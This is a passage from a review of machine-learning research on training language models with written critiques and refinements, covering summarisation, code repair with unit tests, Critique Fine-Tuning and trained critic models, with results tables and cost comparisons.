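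| Best of 64 summaries, chosen by a preference model | – | 45.1 |
| Fine-tuned on refinements, then best of 64 | – | 50.8 |

The earlier gain from 100 critiques did not recur. With 100 critiques, fine-tuning on refinements scored 19.6, the same as fine-tuning on first summaries, and both did worse than the instruction-trained GPT-3. Scheurer and colleagues list many differences that could explain this, including who wrote the critiques. In 2022 the researchers wrote them and described what a better summary would contain, while the paid annotators used later wrote more freely.

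The paper also reports that refinements were better training data than human summaries. The difference was 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.6 in the other, with standard errors of about 1.8, so the safer conclusion is that they were equally good.

The preference model learned from annotators' choices between two summaries, each of which provided one bit of information. Using this model to pick the best of 64 summaries worked better than fine-tuning on refinements, but it requires generating 64 summaries for every request. Combining the two methods worked best. Weston had similarly found that, for questions about films, learning from both rewards and replies worked better than learning from either alone.

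People can also write new critiques of the improved model, which Scheurer and colleagues tried in rounds of 100. A model fine-tuned round after round was no better than one trained once on the same number of first-round refinements (evaluators preferred it 49.4% of the time after two rounds and 50.9% after three). But a model trained from scratch on the pooled refinements of all three rounds won 55.6% of comparisons. The researchers suspected that the first model forgot what it had learned in earlier rounds. Li and colleagues' question-answering network had also done better when they kept its old conversations in the training data.

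### How much the critique contributed

A model may improve a summary simply because someone asks it to try again. Scheurer and colleagues therefore had the model refine summaries with and without the critique. The table's second column shows how often evaluators preferred the refined summary to the first one, and the third shows how often the refined summary addressed the critique's main point.

| New summary | Preferred to the first | Deals with the main point |
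|---|---|---|
| Refinement without the critique | 59.4 | 30.8 |
| Refinement with the critique | 63.9 | 49.6 |
| Best of five refinements with the critique | 69.1 | 57.4 |
| Human summary | 83.2 | 74.0 |

Refinements written with the critique exceeded an even split by 13.9 points, and 9.4 of those points came from asking the model for another attempt. The critique's content also mattered, because the model fixed the main fault much more often when it could read the critique. Even then, it missed that fault half of the time.

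The choice among refinements mattered about as much as the critique, and the researchers found that choice hard to automate. In 2022 they picked the refinement whose embedding (a vector that represents a text's meaning) was most similar to the critique's. With the paid annotators' critiques, this was no better than choosing at random. In 2023 they instead asked a language model whether each refinement incorporated the feedback, and averaged its answers to five wordings of the question. Evaluators preferred the refinement chosen this way to a random one 56% of the time.

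Picking the longest refinement did even better, at 65%. Most critiques were about missing information, and a longer summary can include more of it. Applying this rule doesn't require understanding the critique, and it would fail wherever people want shorter answers.

### Unit tests as a filter

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied the same procedure to short Python programs, which a computer can check more reliably than summaries. Each program had three unit tests, which run it on given inputs and compare the results with the correct ones.

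One task asks for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added the first three numbers. A paid worker commented that it must ignore zero and negative numbers, and a refinement added a line that removes them. The example test in the task description expects 37 for the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7, and the faulty program passes it because all the numbers are positive. A test exposes the fault only if its list includes zero or a negative number. For example, the program would return −2 instead of 6 for the list −5, 1, 2, 3.

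Chen and colleagues used CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters. It made 30 attempts at each of 974 tasks, and they collected critiques for the about 321 tasks it failed every time. Given a worker's comment and one worked example, the model repaired a program on only 2.0% of attempts. The rate was 0.4% when the comment was about a different program, so the model did use the comments' content, but it was about as weak as the similarly sized GPT-3 in the word-removal test. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a copy on 44 faulty programs with the workers' comments and corrections. This repair model succeeded on 19% of attempts.

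The repair model then made 30 attempts at each of 128 other tasks. The researchers kept only programs that passed every test, which left at least one program for 78 of the tasks. They fine-tuned the original model on one such program per task, with the task description as its only input.

Most of the repair model's attempts were wrong, as were most of the BabbleLabble parser's readings, so Chen and colleagues needed this filter for the same reason as Hancock and colleagues. A unit test that expects 37 is much harder to pass by luck than BabbleLabble's check against a single yes/no label. But this filter, like BabbleLabble's, can only select from the candidates it is given. The repair model failed on 50 of the 128 critiques, and it was less likely to succeed when a comment described several bugs.

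Summaries cannot be tested by running them, as programs can. The language model that chose among refinements worked from the same texts alone, and its choices were only a little better than chance.

The table shows the results on 100 test tasks. The first column is the share of programs that pass all tests, and the second is the chance that at least one of ten programs does.

| Training data | One attempt | Ten attempts |
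|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| 78 solutions supplied with the tasks | 22% | 63% |
| 78 programs corrected by workers | 33% | 68% |
| 78 refinements based on workers' comments | 36% | 68% |
| Refinements based on InstructGPT's comments | 25% | 59% |

Training on refinements raised the pass rate by 10 percentage points, three more than training on the workers' own corrections. That lead is small for 100 tasks, and the comparison leaves out some of the workers' effort, because they had corrected programs for all 128 tasks but the researchers trained on the corrections for only the 78 tasks where the repair model had succeeded.

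The supplied solutions were correct, but training on them lowered the pass rate on single attempts. Chen and colleagues suggested that these programs were written in a style unfamiliar to the model. A refinement stays close to what the model would write anyway and changes only the faulty part, so the model has less to learn. Scheurer and colleagues found the same pattern in summaries, where GPT-3 could predict refinements more easily than human-written text.

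In 2023, InstructGPT's comments were a poor substitute for human ones. In a sample of 50, it found nothing wrong with 14% of the faulty programs, and another 8% of its comments were irrelevant. Training on InstructGPT's comments for up to 200 tasks did not close the gap with human comments, though the researchers expected better models to narrow it.

### Learning to write the critique

By 2025, researchers could obtain critiques from a much stronger model. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, used GPT-4o to write 50,000 of them and changed what the student model learns. The student reads a question x and somebody's answer y, and training makes GPT-4o's critique c more probable:

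loss = −ln P(c | x, y)

At test time, the student receives only a question and answers it without writing a critique or revising its answer. Its training data contains no refinements.

The questions, mostly mathematical, came from educational websites, and other language models had extracted and rewritten the answers. GPT-4o judged 56% of the answers correct, but elsewhere the paper gives an error rate of over 50%. One question was how mitosis, a type of cell division, sustains life. The answer included the claim that mitosis produces eggs and sperm, and GPT-4o pointed out in its critique that they come from a different process, meiosis.

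Wang and colleagues trained three models of about 7 billion parameters, each on 50,000 examples. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Website answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Website answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
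| GPT-4o's critiques of website answers | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat training on the best of the other datasets by 3.5 to 10.4 points. The benefit with noisy data is clearest for Qwen2.5, where imitating the website answers reduced accuracy from 37.4 to 20.2, while learning to criticise answers from the same collection raised it to 48.6.

The averages need some care because they give the same weight to every test, including a competition with only 30 questions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the critique-trained Qwen2.5-Math scored 90.9%, slightly below its 91.6% before this training. Its largest gain was on Minerva-Math, where it scored 42.3% after training on critiques, compared with 25.7% after training on GPT-4o's answers.

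Wang and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Critiques are longer than ordinary answers, but training on a set of shorter critiques still gave Qwen2.5-Math an average of 55.2. Training on critiques of answers that Qwen2.5-Math had written itself gave 55.1, so the answers did not need to come from the website. Adding 50,000 high-quality worked solutions to the critiques lowered the score to 54.8.

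None of these tests separates the effect of learning to criticize from the effect of the information in the critiques. A critique of a wrong answer often contains a correct line of reasoning, as the one about meiosis did, so the student may be learning the subject from GPT-4o's explanations. Training on critiques paired with other answers would help show how much the results depend on judging the particular answer, and is the kind of control that Mu and colleagues used for image descriptions.

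### Forward prediction and Critique Fine-Tuning

Critique Fine-Tuning closely resembles the forward prediction that Weston tested in 2016, though Wang and colleagues do not cite him or mention forward prediction. They say the idea came from how people learn, and the closest earlier work they name is a reward model that writes a critique before scoring.

| | Forward prediction | Critique Fine-Tuning |
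|---|---|---|
| Input in training | Story or facts, question, an answer | Question, an answer |
| Target | The teacher's reply, chosen from a list | The critique, written word by word |
| Source of the answers | A simulated student, later the learner itself | Websites, or the untrained model |
| Teacher | A script or workers, who knew the right answer | GPT-4o, without a reference answer |
| Rewards | None | None |
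| Path from reply to answer | Through the probabilities of the possible answers | Through shared parameters only |
| At test time | Answers the question | Answers the question |

In both methods a learner gets better at answering by predicting what a teacher would say about an answer. They differ mainly in how predicting the reply improves the answers. Weston built his network so that it could predict the reply well only by giving the right answer a high probability. Wang and colleagues built in no such link, but their student uses the same parameters to write critiques and to solve problems, and it has to work out much of a solution to predict whether GPT-4o will reject an answer.

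The older method failed when the replies lacked variety, as when Li and colleagues' learner collapsed. Wang and colleagues' critiques are varied, because right and wrong answers are both common in their data and even a favourable critique usually explains something. They also trained for a single pass over a fixed set of answers. If a student repeatedly criticised its own answers as they improved, the critiques could lose their variety, but their experiments did not test this.

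Scheurer and colleagues cite Weston, Li and Hancock as researchers who used language feedback to rank candidate outputs, whereas they themselves wanted to generate new ones. In an experiment that lies between the two approaches, they trained GPT-3 to read a summary and write first the critique and then the refinement. This model scored 26.1 in the second evaluation above, ten points less than the model trained on refinements alone. They attributed the lower score to the difficulty of writing both and thought that more data or better settings might help.

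That model also had to write a critique during the test, which Critique Fine-Tuning avoids. When Wang and colleagues let their student criticise and revise its own solutions, accuracy on the MATH test fell from 80.2% to 77.9% at best. Part of the drop came from the more random sampling that repeated attempts require, since direct answers sampled the same way scored 78.8%. The student also overlooked its own errors and rejected correct solutions. For example, it correctly answered that there are 16 ways to pair four bowls with four glasses, then called its reasoning flawed.

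*Double-Checker* (2025) trains a model to critique and revise its own solutions. Each training example contains a question, a first solution, a critique and, if the solution was wrong, new reasoning and a new solution. The critique consists of an analysis of the solution, suggested improvements and a verdict. At test time, the model critiques and revises its solution until it judges the answer correct.

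### Errors in the critiques

Wang and colleagues read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found mistakes in about 20%, about twice the rate that Camburu and colleagues had estimated for paid workers' explanations. With a sample this small, GPT-4o's true rate could be from 11% to 33%.

Checking a critique can be as hard as writing one. In one example, GPT-4o accepted (−5 ± i√4191)/86 as the roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5. The paper correctly lists this as a missed error, but the solution it prints instead, (−25 ± 5i√213)/86, is also wrong. Multiplying the equation by 5 gives 43x² + 25x + 28 = 0, whose roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86, so the only mistake in the original answer was writing −5 instead of −25.

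The student improved despite these errors, much as BabbleLabble's classifiers improved despite mislabeled sentences. Critique quality still mattered. When the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, Qwen2.5-Math scored 52.0 instead of 57.1. The paper compares the 52.0 with the model's score of 40.4 after training on verified website answers, but it is only 1.6 points higher than the model's score after training on GPT-4o's own answers.

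As with misread explanations, the greater danger is an error that a teacher makes consistently. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this for critiques written by language models and recommends auditing them for bias. When a model is trained on refinements, a wrong critique can also lead directly to a wrong training example. Chen and colleagues checked the workers' comments by hand and ran the unit tests, which protected against this. Scheurer and colleagues' summaries had neither safeguard.

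A critique can also stay in the model's input during training, so that the model learns how a comment leads to a correction. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trace a shift from Scheurer and colleagues' method, which leaves the critique out, to work from 2024 and 2025 that keeps it. They caution that a model trained with critiques in its input may learn to follow even incorrect ones, and they expect the main difficulty to move from producing feedback to verifying it.

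### What critiques cost

Scheurer and colleagues found that annotators took 61.5 seconds on average to choose the better of two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a critique and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. Writing a critique thus took only 7% less time than writing a summary, and the two were about equally useful for training. An annotator could have made about three comparisons in the time it took to write one critique. At this rate, writing all 5,000 critiques would take about 250 hours.

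The saving could be larger for long outputs, where a comment is much shorter than a corrected version. Chen and colleagues' figures don't show whether it is, because they combine the work of writing the critique and the corrected program. Workers took 27 minutes per program on average and earned $23. Chen and colleagues count 122 critiques, 44 for the repair model and 78 that led to a usable program. Including the 50 that did not brings the total to 172, or about $4,000.

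Language models made it possible to produce far more critiques. At three minutes each, people would need about 2,500 hours to write the 50,000 that GPT-4o produced. Wang and colleagues do not report what these critiques cost, but they emphasise that training took eight GPU-hours (eight Nvidia H100 chips for one hour), compared with 1,152 for SimpleRL, a reinforcement learning method that reached a similar average (50.9 against 50.2). The eight hours exclude generating the critiques. One of the five tests in that comparison was also used to choose the best version of their model, which gives it a slight advantage.

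### Training the critic

Another line of work trains a separate critic for use at test time. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024), GPT-4 produced structured feedback based on known categories of error. The researchers converted this feedback to prose, had GPT-4 write a refinement from it, and fine-tuned smaller models on both the critiques and the refinements. Like Chen and colleagues' repair model, this gave small models a skill that in 2022 had seemed to require 175 billion parameters. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reports that a trained critic with 7 billion parameters outperformed an untrained one with 70 billion. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming.

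Reinforcement learning may be a better way to train a critic than imitating good critiques. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic fine-tuned on example critiques raised another model's accuracy on the MATH test by 7.3 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 6.1 points for one with 7 billion. Training the critic by reinforcement learning added a further 7.1 points for the smaller model, averaged over three data sets. On one of these, AQuA, fine-tuned critics could lower accuracy.

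Most of these studies collected their critiques once, before training. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) describes this as typical of earlier work, in which people usually supplied the feedback and researchers used it to improve single replies. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) instead collects an expert's comments during training and uses them to improve a reward model, which then scores the learner's outputs in the expert's place. Fine-tuning the reward model on the comments closed all or nearly all of the performance gap with up to 20 times less expert data. Putting the comments in the reward model's prompt required up to 50 times less, but closed only about a third of the gap. The study used a language model as the expert in both of its tasks, so it did not measure how much time a human expert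 would save.
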